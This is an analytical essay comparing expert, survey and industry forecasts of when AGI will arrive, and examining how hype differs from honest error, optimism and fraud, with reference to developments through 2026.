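| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | Before January 2029 | AGI, roughly a system that can do what very skilled people do in important jobs |
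| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | March 2025 | 2030 to 2035 | AGI, a system with all the complex abilities people have |

The four men predicted different dates. Hassabis's range begins a year after Altman's ends, and Musk's first date had passed before Amodei's range began. They also described different things. Altman's AGI has to match skilled people in important jobs, a lower standard than Amodei's "almost all things". Their confidence ranged from Altman's "probably" to the 100% Musk gave his 2030 prediction.

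Amodei was more careful in writing. In an October 2024 essay, he described "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on a task for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He did not include the possibility of a longer wait in his Davos sentence of January 2025.

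### Karpathy, Sutskever and LeCun

Some of the best-known researchers outside the largest American laboratories expected AGI to take longer. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the industry's "year of agents" would be better called the decade of agents. He used OpenAI's early definition of AGI, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He thought the agents of 2025 fell short of a human employee because they could not retain what they learned on the job, were poor at operating a computer, and were not reliable enough. He considered these problems solvable but difficult. He said his ten-year estimate was a feeling, formed over about fifteen years in the field watching other people's predictions.

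Karpathy added afterwards that his timelines were five to ten times more pessimistic than those he heard in his San Francisco industry circle, but that he was still bullish. That implies people around him expected AGI in one or two years. His own date, about 2035, is still twelve years earlier than the HLMI date in the survey of AI researchers.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, spoke to Patel a month later. He divided recent history into an age of research up to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power, and it had appealed to companies because the returns were predictable. Sutskever thought scaling would keep producing improvements but that something important would still be missing, because models generalise much worse than people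 do. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, and a person to one who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. The second student, he said, would probably have the better career. He expected a system that learns as well as a human to arrive in five to twenty years.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start a company at the end of 2025, was more sceptical about language models themselves. He argued that no amount of scaling would bring them to human-level intelligence, because text carries too little information about the physical world. One of his arguments is a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, which makes

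16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10^14 bytes.

Yann LeCun calculated that a child takes in about as much data through the eyes as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person many thousands of years to read. He concluded that AI needs to learn from video and other sensory data, and to build an internal model of how the world behaves. But the two totals don't show how much a child or a model learns, because most of what an eye takes in during one second is nearly the same as in the second before. People blind from birth also become intelligent adults on far less data.

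None of the three thought AGI was impossible, and Karpathy and Sutskever both thought it could arrive within about ten years. They disagreed with the lab leaders mainly about whether existing methods would be enough. Sutskever and LeCun also had an interest in the question, since their companies both depend on the idea that new research can achieve more than bigger data centres.

### Surveys of AI researchers

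In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method and gave no date, so the result doesn't show that researchers think AGI is far away, although people often cite it as evidence of that. Sutskever could have answered with the 76% and still expected human-level learning by 2030. It is also unclear what respondents counted as a current approach. Reasoning models were about six months old, and respondents could have seen them either as more scaling or as the kind of new idea that scaling needed.

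The usual source for forecast dates is the survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It did not publish the December 2024 results until 2026, so the "expert" dates circulating in 2025 came from October 2023, before the first reasoning models. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 (15%) answered. They offered payment and kept the invitation vague to avoid disproportionately attracting people with strong views on AI risk. Each respondent saw a random subset of the questions.

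The organisers asked some people for the years by which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked others for the chance that it would arrive within certain numbers of years. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2060 date from the 2022 survey, which took place about a year before.

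The third survey, LEAP, began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported its first three rounds in November. The organisers picked 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so the panel was not a random sample. It included highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at frontier AI companies and policy specialists. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each round and wrote out their reasons.

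Most of LEAP's questions are about outcomes that can later be measured. The median expert predicted that by 2030 generative AI would assist with 18% of working hours in the United States, up from about 4% in late 2024, and that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. Members of the public predicted 10% and 50%. The organisers had told respondents that the current share of working hours was 2%, a figure from an early draft of their source study, so the working-hours forecasts might have been higher with the revised figure.

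The experts disagreed a lot, so their median forecasts do not represent a consensus. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Across all the questions that allowed a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty.

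### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Question | 10% chance (2023 survey) | 50% chance (2023 survey) | 50% chance (2022 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
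| Full automation of labour: every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, full automation of occupations should come first. Respondents placed it 69 years later than machines that can do every task, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that this surprised the survey's organisers. Respondents were assigned one of the two questions at random, so the two groups cannot have differed much in knowledge or temperament, and the difference must come from the questions.

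The preceding questions may have contributed. People in the occupations group first estimated when machines could replace particular workers, including surgeons and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, so they had a hard case in mind when they reached the question about full automation. The phrase "every task" is more abstract and probably makes people think of tests and software. People may also think a job involves more than its separate tasks, such as deciding which of them matters today. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that respondents in earlier years showed the same pattern.

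*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the effect of question wording as one of the main limitations of expert surveys. Amodei's date of 2027 and the researchers' date of 2047 are 20 years apart, less than a third of the gap between 2047 and 2116 that a change of wording produced within a single group of researchers. The same survey could be cited to make lab leaders look reckless, using the 2116 date, or reasonable, using the 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027.

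### LEAP's "rapid progress" question

Murphy and colleagues compared their panel with the lab leaders by asking about three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the "rapid" scenario, it outperforms every human software engineer, writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, develops new cures for cancer by itself and does years of research in days or weeks. The "moderate" scenario falls between them. In the report, published on 10 November 2025, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

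The organisers asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The answers are therefore forecasts of vote share, not the probability of each scenario. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, for example, may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

Respondents' answers can't be turned back into probabilities without knowing how they read the question, as an example with two imaginary experts shows. The first is sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. The second thinks there is a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that the whole panel will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Both can answer 23%, although the first sees no chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice and the second sees a 23% chance. The second expert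 could also reasonably answer 0%, since that is the most likely vote share.

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where the Forecasting Research Institute had announced the results, found the problem. Within days of the release, one of them objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious and that respondents could not choose anything slower. While checking the exact wording in the report's appendix, the same reader noticed that the question was about shares of the panel, and raised this on 20 November. One of the report's co-authors defended the use of probabilities on the grounds that, when no measurement can settle a question, forecasters sometimes use a group's later judgement, which lets organisers reward accurate answers. But the co-author agreed that the description needed changing, and added that some respondents had thought the slow scenario had already happened,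 which shows how differently people read the same text.

Another forum user, titotal, raised the matter with the Forecasting Research Institute, which by 2 December had corrected both the report and its forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. In the new wording, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. Titotal then published a full explanation of the error.

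The corrected result still suggests that experts expected only a minority of their colleagues to see rapid progress by 2030, but it is weaker evidence about the lab leaders than the original report implied. A problem remains even after the correction, because the rapid scenario requires much more than some definitions of AGI do. An expert could have agreed with Altman that AI would match skilled people in important jobs by 2029 and still have chosen "moderate".

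### Why lab leaders gave earlier dates

Lab leaders may have given early dates because they see models months before the public does. If so, people in industry should have expected faster progress than academics did. In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and these were rarely statistically significant. This is only a partial test, because "industry" covers many people who have never used an unreleased model.

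The lab leaders' disagreement also counts against this explanation. All four had inside knowledge, yet their dates for human-level AI differed by up to ten years. Seeing each new model a few months early could justify a date a few months earlier, or perhaps a year or two earlier if the private results showed a trend speeding up, but it is hard to see how it could justify a date twenty years earlier. Only private evidence that AI had started to speed up AI research might do so, because progress could then depart from any past trend, and there was little sign of that in 2025.

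Selection explains more of the early dates than inside information or fundraising does. Someone who expects AGI within a few years has a stronger reason to found or join an AI company than someone who expects it in 2060. The effect also appears among people who don't run companies. The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were typically junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, 17 years earlier than the average of AI Impacts' respondents. They had no access to a lab leader's secrets and no funding round to promote, but they had chosen to spend their time forecasting AI and belonged to a community in which early dates were normal.

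The press then narrows the range of views further by reporting chief executives who name a year for AGI rather than professors who are unsure. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey of AI researchers whose organisers complained that the range of views in the field was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", some of them heads of AI companies.

AI Impacts also checked its survey for selection bias. Women were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to reply and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. Only about 10% of respondents had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. None of these imbalances looks large enough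 to explain a gap of twenty years, although the 85% who did not answer may think differently in ways that nobody measured.

Money is the other obvious motive. Musk, Altman and Amodei were all raising very large sums from investors, and predicting AGI before 2030 makes an AI company look more valuable. Hassabis, whose laboratory belongs to Google and doesn't need to raise its own capital, gave the latest date of the four. This is consistent with fundraising having an influence, but four people are far too few to establish it, and Hassabis may have had a stricter definition of AGI in mind. People can also believe a claim they have an incentive to make. Those who have bet their careers on AGI arriving soon are likely to be sincere about it, and investors are likely to fund the people who sound most sincere.

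### How views moved in 2026

LEAP repeated one of its 2025 questions in its eighth round, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, on which the writer Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who had taken part both times:

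| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

These are modest changes. About three-quarters of participants shifted their forecast by no more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more. The superforecasters changed their forecasts the most and nearly caught up with the experts.

The same round included a direct question about AGI that avoids the ambiguity of the scenario question, because a majority of the panel either agrees that AGI exists or does not. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

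The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so a newspaper report that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be misleading. Allowing for the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, its probability is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because the medians of separate questions may come from different people. They suggest that the typical expert saw roughly a one in five chance of AGI within 13 years, which is a large probability for such a major event.

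Superforecasters gave the same 80% but a median year of 2047, slightly earlier than the experts. On METR's time horizon measure, the median superforecaster expected a model that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, and the median expert expected one by 2030. In 2025, superforecasters had expected slightly less progress than experts overall. Because superforecasters are outside the industry, their shift is better evidence that AI had surpassed expectations than lab leaders' statements are.

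In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They said the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control. The statement gives no date for AGI and doesn't use the term. In personal comments, some signatories said the speed of progress had surprised them. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had worked on capability evaluations for three years, called the recent pace "a shock". Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, thought the laboratories were very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

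Amodei signed too, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the statement had support from leaders as well as employees. It is not a survey, since people chose whether to sign, and the number of signatures doesn't show how many colleagues read it and declined. But it is some evidence about motive. If people predicted early dates only to attract investors, it would be odd for them to also ask for the means to slow down. A cynic could answer that a slowdown for everyone protects the leading companies, and that warnings about a technology's power also advertise it. Neither answer explains very well why more than a thousand employees would sign the request in their own names.

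By the autumn, concern about automated AI research had spread beyond the companies. The computer scientist Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that AI systems designing better AI systems was an abstract, futuristic idea until recently, but that the abilities of current models make it seem plausible. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Their answers do not show when they expect AGI. A researcher can want a slowdown because AGI seems close, because today's systems already do harm, or because a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 is too high to ignore.

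## What hype is, and how it differs from error, optimism and fraud

Critics of the AI industry dismissed many of the lab leaders' early dates for AGI as hype. People commonly use the word for forecasts that failed, forecasts that were merely hopeful, lies, and true announcements they were tired of hearing. These need different responses, since lying to investors may justify legal action, but a person whose careful forecast failed may still be worth listening to.

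### A definition

Hype here means public claims that raise expectations of a technology beyond what the evidence at the time supports. Scholars agree that hype involves excess but disagree about what counts. Caulfield, in a commentary on genetics research, suggests defining it as "inappropriate exaggeration" of a science's state or potential benefits. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) quotes Placani's definition, "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". Placani's definition fits an advertisement for an existing product better than a prediction about 2030, which does not describe the performance of any existing system.

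*Understanding the Problem of “Hype”* (Intemann, 2022) defines hype as exaggeration of the positive aspects of science that undermines the goals of science communication in a particular context. Intemann adds that calling something hype involves value judgements, including how much evidence a claim needs. That reasonably depends on what people will do if they believe the claim. The claim that a chatbot writes good emails needs less support than the claim that a country should rebuild its electricity grid for AI.

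The definition used here compares the probability that a claim conveys to its audience with the probability that the evidence supports. If someone announces that a die will certainly land on six, the claim conveys a probability of 100%, but the evidence supports about 17%. The claim is inflated regardless of how the die lands or whether the speaker is sincere.

| Case | Does the claim go beyond the evidence of the time? | Does the speaker believe it? | Does it come true? |
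|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Yes | Either | Either |
| Honest forecast that fails | No | Yes | No |
| Optimism | Yes, but as a private or openly labelled hope | Yes | Either |
| Fraud | Yes | No | Usually not |
| True claim made loudly | No | Yes | Yes |

An honest, well-reasoned forecast can still be wrong. If the evidence supports an 80% chance and the forecaster says 80%, the event will still fail to happen one time in five. Forecasters can also underestimate progress, as Willison did in January 2025 when he predicted that agents would not happen.

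Optimism becomes hype when a forecast reaches the public without the forecaster's doubts. Amodei's October 2024 essay allowed for a long wait, and his sentence at Davos did not. His beliefs need not have changed in between, but a listener at Davos would have thought a short wait more likely than a reader of the essay would have.

Fraud requires knowingly making a false statement to get someone to act on it. Elizabeth Holmes, convicted in 2022 of defrauding investors, had misrepresented what her company's blood-testing machines could already do. Her claims were also hype, so the two categories overlap. A prediction about AGI is much harder to prosecute because there is no fact yet for it to contradict, although a company could commit fraud by inventing test results to support it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, rejects the comparison between AI leaders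 and Holmes, arguing that the AI companies' technology verifiably works in many fields.

Publicizing a result widely is not hype unless the publicity exaggerates it. When reasoning models reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a company could have advertised this result everywhere without exaggerating, but not if the advertisements had led people to think the models were as good at everything mathematicians do.

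### Claims that looked inflated and came true

Williams recalls a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. If an AI company had promised this result at the time of the tournament, it would have been right, but some of the best forecasters in the world would have thought the promise absurd.

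Whether such a promise would have been hype depends on how the company phrased it. An unqualified promise would have been hype that happened to come true, because nothing known in 2022 made a gold medal certain. A claim of a 30% chance is harder to classify, because capable people disagreed about what the evidence supported.

The outcome can help to settle that disagreement. The bolder forecaster gave the gold medal a 30% chance, about 13 times the superforecasters' 2.3%. Someone who had thought the superforecasters four times as likely to be right should therefore, after the medal was won, have thought the bolder forecaster about three times as likely to be right (13 ÷ 4). A single result can be good evidence that a claim was better founded than it looked, without proving it.

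Williams's other example is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026. Williams thinks it has held up surprisingly well. A scenario describes one possible course of events and so conveys much less than certainty, which makes it hard to call hype even if readers found it wild. But Williams chose two cases in which the bolder view did well, and people remember such cases more readily than wild forecasts that failed. Showing how often wild forecasts succeed would require counting both.

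The speaker may also be the only one who has the evidence. A lab leader who has seen an unreleased model do something new may make a well-founded claim that looks exactly like hype to outsiders. Listeners cannot tell the difference until the company shows its results, and until then they have little reason to believe the claim in full.

*Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of a book about the digital economy, disputes the view of many scholars that people can tell hype from substance only in hindsight. Industry analysts cannot verify a promise about the future, but they can question the company that made it, compare it with other promises and judge which are more plausible. The definition of hype requires this judgement, which is a more modest task than predicting the outcome.

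### How promises become requirements

Sociologists who study new technologies often care less about whether a promise is true than about what people do because of it. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that expectations give many scientific ventures their momentum, especially before there is a product whose usefulness anyone can test. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), a journal editorial, presents this line of research.

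Its central idea comes from Harro van Lente, one of the editorial's four authors. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, a doctoral thesis whose cases include the worldwide race for high-definition television, argues that people convert promises into requirements. The process runs in a cycle:

1. Someone makes a broad promise, for example that AGI is a few years away.
2. Funders, governments, rivals and customers take an interest and translate the promise into narrower demands. A laboratory must have a data centre of a certain size by a certain date, or a country must not let another get there first.
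3. People then measure progress against those demands.
4. Depending on the results, the promoters strengthen the promise, qualify it or drop it, and the cycle begins again.

After the second step, ignoring the promise becomes risky. The head of a cloud company may privately doubt that AGI is near, but if every competitor is building for it, not building is a risk too. An outsider who sees them all building might conclude that they all believe AGI is near, when some are only reacting to one another. Joly and Le Renard (2021) similarly describe promises as devices that make a new technology seem necessary and coordinate the expectations of many different people.

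The AI Now Institute sees this happening with AGI. It argues that talk of a race makes AGI seem inevitable, because if one company doesn't build it, another will. It says this gives governments an excuse not to deal with the effects of existing AI. It also cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme to advance AI. Its supporters hoped for new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate the field. The programme did not achieve even its own goals.

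Acting on a promise can also help make it true. Investors who expect better models fund the computers that companies use to train them. An expectation can therefore run ahead of the evidence one year and be well supported three years later. Still, the Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002, finds that as a field matures, its early hype often proves vastly out of proportion to the results.

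Expectations of a single product also change faster than expectations of a whole field, which is one reason many people could be disappointed by GPT-5 in August 2025 and still believe that AGI was close.

### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described how confidence in a technology varies with distance from the work. The engineers and scientists who produce the knowledge are quite uncertain, because they know how the tests went and what the tests left out. People committed to the technology who see only the finished results, such as programme managers and users, are the least uncertain. Outsiders who distrust the institution, or who back a rival technology, are very uncertain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance, the people in the middle form a dip, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

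Some of the evidence on AI fits this pattern well. Karpathy, who has trained AI models, expected AGI much later than the people around him in the industry. METR's employees reported smaller gains from AI than the other groups in its 2026 survey. The developers in METR's first trial, who were users of the technology, wrongly believed it had made them faster.

Lab leaders are harder to place. Amodei and Hassabis trained as scientists and lead research organisations, but they now see much of the work through reports from their staff. They may also be experts in one field but not in another that their forecasts depend on. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, says drug developers are aghast at Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Hassabis is an insider in AI, but in drug trials, where much of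 the delay would occur, he is closer to the middle of MacKenzie's graph.

Other evidence does not fit the trough. LEAP found only small differences between industry staff, academic computer scientists and other experts, whereas the trough predicts a clear gap. When laboratory employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, several said the speed of recent progress had surprised them. People close to the work do seem uncertain, but their uncertainty includes the possibility that the technology will do better than expected. The trough is therefore a good reason to ask how a confident speaker knows something, but weak grounds for assuming that the builders privately expect less than their executives do.

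### Gartner's hype cycle

The "hype correction" that the press reported in December 2025 recalls a well-known chart, the hype cycle. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, introduced it in 1995. It plots expectations of a technology over time, and CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology* lists its five phases:

1. Innovation trigger: a public announcement or demonstration attracts attention.
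2. Peak of inflated expectations: enthusiasm exceeds what the technology can do.
3. Trough of disillusionment: results disappoint and interest falls.
4. Slope of enlightenment: users learn what the technology is good for.
5. Plateau of productivity: the technology settles into ordinary use.

*Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* describes how the chart's purpose changed. Fenn recalled in an interview that it began as an "adopter beware type of message", warning companies not to buy unproven technology at the peak. Gartner's clients later used it to time their investments. A cautious company could wait, while an aggressive one could buy during the trough, when its competitors had lost interest.

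The chart is popular but has weak empirical support. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and got results that disagreed with Gartner's reports. They suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within established models of how technologies develop, without assuming that every technology goes through all of them in order. They did not conclude that hype is imaginary. Other researchers have called the cycle a folk theory, a plausible story that people pass on without testing.

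The shape is also comforting, because on the chart every disappointment leads to a recovery. Real technologies can fall into the trough and stay there. Saying in December 2025 that AI is "in the trough of disillusionment" therefore implies that it will eventually succeed, and saying that it is "at the peak" implies that it will fall. The chart is not evidence for either prediction.

Expectations can also fall while the technology improves. GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, yet by November the best model's time horizon on METR's original tasks had roughly doubled. A drop in enthusiasm shows that people had expected more than they got, so it is a poor measure of AI progress.

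### Deep hype

The hype cycle assumes that disappointment arrives within a few years. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that the promise of AGI doesn't follow this pattern. Ordinary hype creates short-lived urgency and often ends when the product arrives and people can judge it. "Deep hype" is long-term overpromising about a transformation of civilisation that is too distant and vague for anyone to check now. Attention and investment can therefore continue for much longer.

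In this account, promoters benefit from uncertainty about what AGI is, what it would be for, when it will arrive and what it will be worth. They also benefit from uncertainty about its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, ethics and human survival. This uncertainty leaves room for what Belsunces Gonçalves calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined futures that people do not recognise as fiction because they come from scientists and engineers. Vagueness also makes a promise resilient, because promoters can redefine a general-purpose technology after every setback. It is harder to recover from the failure of a narrowly defined technology such as insulin, which either works or does not.

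Venture capital, which Belsunces Gonçalves considers central to deep hype, suits such promises. A fund can expect most of its investments to fail and still do well if a few succeed enormously. A 2% chance of a hundredfold return doubles the investment on average. Investors can therefore put billions into AGI while thinking it very unlikely to succeed, so the size of an investment is weak evidence of how likely they think success is.

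The concept applies to some claims about AGI much better than to others. A promise that AGI will one day end scarcity has no date and no test. Musk's claim that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025 had a date, and LEAP's definition of AGI has a test that a panel can vote on. People can also check intermediate steps using measures such as METR's time horizon. A claim about the distant future is hype only if it also conveys more confidence than the evidence supports; otherwise every long-range forecast would qualify, including gloomy ones by sceptics. Belsunces Gonçalves analyses statements by AGI's promoters but does not measure how fast the technology is advancing.

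### Words with two meanings

Some inflated expectations come from vocabulary. LaCroix and colleagues argue that many AI terms have both a narrow technical meaning and a rich everyday one, and that speakers can benefit from the everyday meaning and fall back on the technical one if challenged. They call this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting".

"Reasoning" is one of their main examples. In a well-known paper on the technique behind reasoning models, Wei and colleagues used the word for producing intermediate text before an answer. They explicitly left open whether the network was actually "reasoning", in quotation marks, but used the word without them in their title, which states that the technique "elicits reasoning". Later technical reports, including those for GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1, used the word without the caveat. "Agent" has a similar history. Technically, it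 means little more than a model using tools in a loop, but Google describes agents in terms of reasoning, planning, memory and a level of autonomy.

Nobody has to intend any deception. LaCroix and colleagues use "strategic" to refer to a word's foreseeable effects and the rewards institutions offer for using it, and they accept that a speaker may sincerely hold one of the interpretations. The habit dates back to at least 1955, when John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to attract funding. Soon afterwards, the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected an early computer to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

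The argument explains how a literally defensible statement can raise expectations too far. For example, a company can announce that it is close to "AGI", let investors imagine a machine that can do anything, and explain when challenged that it meant one that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks. But LaCroix and colleagues analyse words and headlines, and do not test how much the words change what readers believe. A misleading name also does not change a system's results. Reasoning models solved many more mathematics problems than their predecessors, and would have done so under the name "intermediate-text models". A reasonable check on any announcement is to replace the term with its technical description and see whether the claim is still impressive.

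### Warnings of catastrophe as hype

Most definitions of hype concern exaggerated benefits, but a warning can also raise expectations of a technology's power. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over fears about the direction of AI, and Evan Hubinger, who works there, put the risk of human extinction within a decade at 10% or more. Ball believes both were sincere, but argues that alarm can still help sell a product, because one that could end civilisation must be very powerful. He also complains that journalists did not ask how Hubinger had arrived at the number. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) uses "criti-hype" to mean promoting a technology through exaggerated self-criticism.

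The AI Now Institute thinks that such warnings have strengthened the industry, because they portray flawed systems as all-powerful and encourage the idea of an arms race with China. Other critics think the warnings distract from existing harms, such as fraud and deepfakes. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, sees a contradiction that AI leaders have to manage. To raise capital, they must emphasise AI's transformative power, but the more transformative AI is, the less plausible it is that private companies should be in charge of it.

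Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the marketing theory does not fit the facts. Researchers without a company to promote are just as worried. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Amodei was discussing the danger from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, risking $2 million in shares. LeCun runs a company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, so financial interest does not always produce warnings.

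This is a strong reply to the charge of insincerity, but a sincere warning can still be hype. Whether Hubinger's 10% was inflated depends on the evidence for it, not on his good faith or the number of worried colleagues. The argument from Ball and the AI Now Institute has a similar gap, because a warning that helps a company's sales isn't necessarily exaggerated. A pharmaceutical company, for example, would profit from a true warning about an epidemic.

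### The argument from interest

Many sceptics go further and use the industry's motives to reject the belief in near AGI altogether. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Those who predict near AGI profit when others believe them.
2. Claims by people who profit from being believed are weak evidence.
3. The belief in near AGI rests on such claims.
4. The belief is therefore unsupported.

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that AGI is a vague term whose definitions mostly suit the finances of those who claim to be building it, or the ideology of its believers. Their examples include the $100 billion profit threshold in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. They say the term helps the industry attract capital and public money, and avoid limits on AI. The AI Now Institute adds that the promise that AGI is near keeps investors funding ever larger data centres, which favours the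 few companies that already own the most computing power.

This argument is convincing about lab leaders, but much less so about the other people who expect AGI soon. Superforecasters have no AI product to sell, and Kokotajlo put his own money at risk. Sceptics have things to sell too. LeCun has a company to promote, and Hanna and Bender recommend their own book, *The AI Con*, below their essay. Dismissing everyone with something to sell would leave very few people on either side.

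A statement is strong evidence if the speaker would be much more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Speakers who benefit from a claim may make it either way, which weakens it as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a lab leader would have a 90% chance of predicting this if it were true and a 60% chance if it were false, since the prediction helps with fundraising either way. Hearing the prediction should multiply the listener's odds by 1.5 (90 ÷ 60), which raises the probability to 27%. If a disinterested expert would instead have a 70% chance of predicting it if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false, the expert's prediction should multiply the original odds by 7, which raises the probability to 64%.

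These numbers are invented, but they show why a speaker's vested interest is a reason to give a prediction less weight rather than dismiss it. If a leader would make the same prediction whether or not it was true, it provides no evidence, and the listener should stay at 20%. Ball goes further and argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. That may be true of their judgement about AI's social effects, but they also know things about the models that outsiders do not. Williams thinks we should not completely dismiss the views of tech leaders and AI engineers, because they built technology that works.

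**What the belief rests on.** The public hears about AGI mostly from the companies, and the AI Now Institute contrasts the spread of the belief with researchers' doubts. It cites the AAAI survey, in which 76% doubted that scaling would lead to AGI and 84% considered the kind of neural network behind large models insufficient for it.

But some reasons to take near-term AGI seriously don't depend on statements by lab leaders. Williams points to the growth in METR's time horizons and to results from 2026. That year, AI systems found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software and produced a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, and a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Other people can check a proof regardless of who profits from it. METR relies on AI companies for access to unreleased models, so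 its measurements are not wholly independent of the industry, but it publishes its methods and has reported results that were awkward for those companies.

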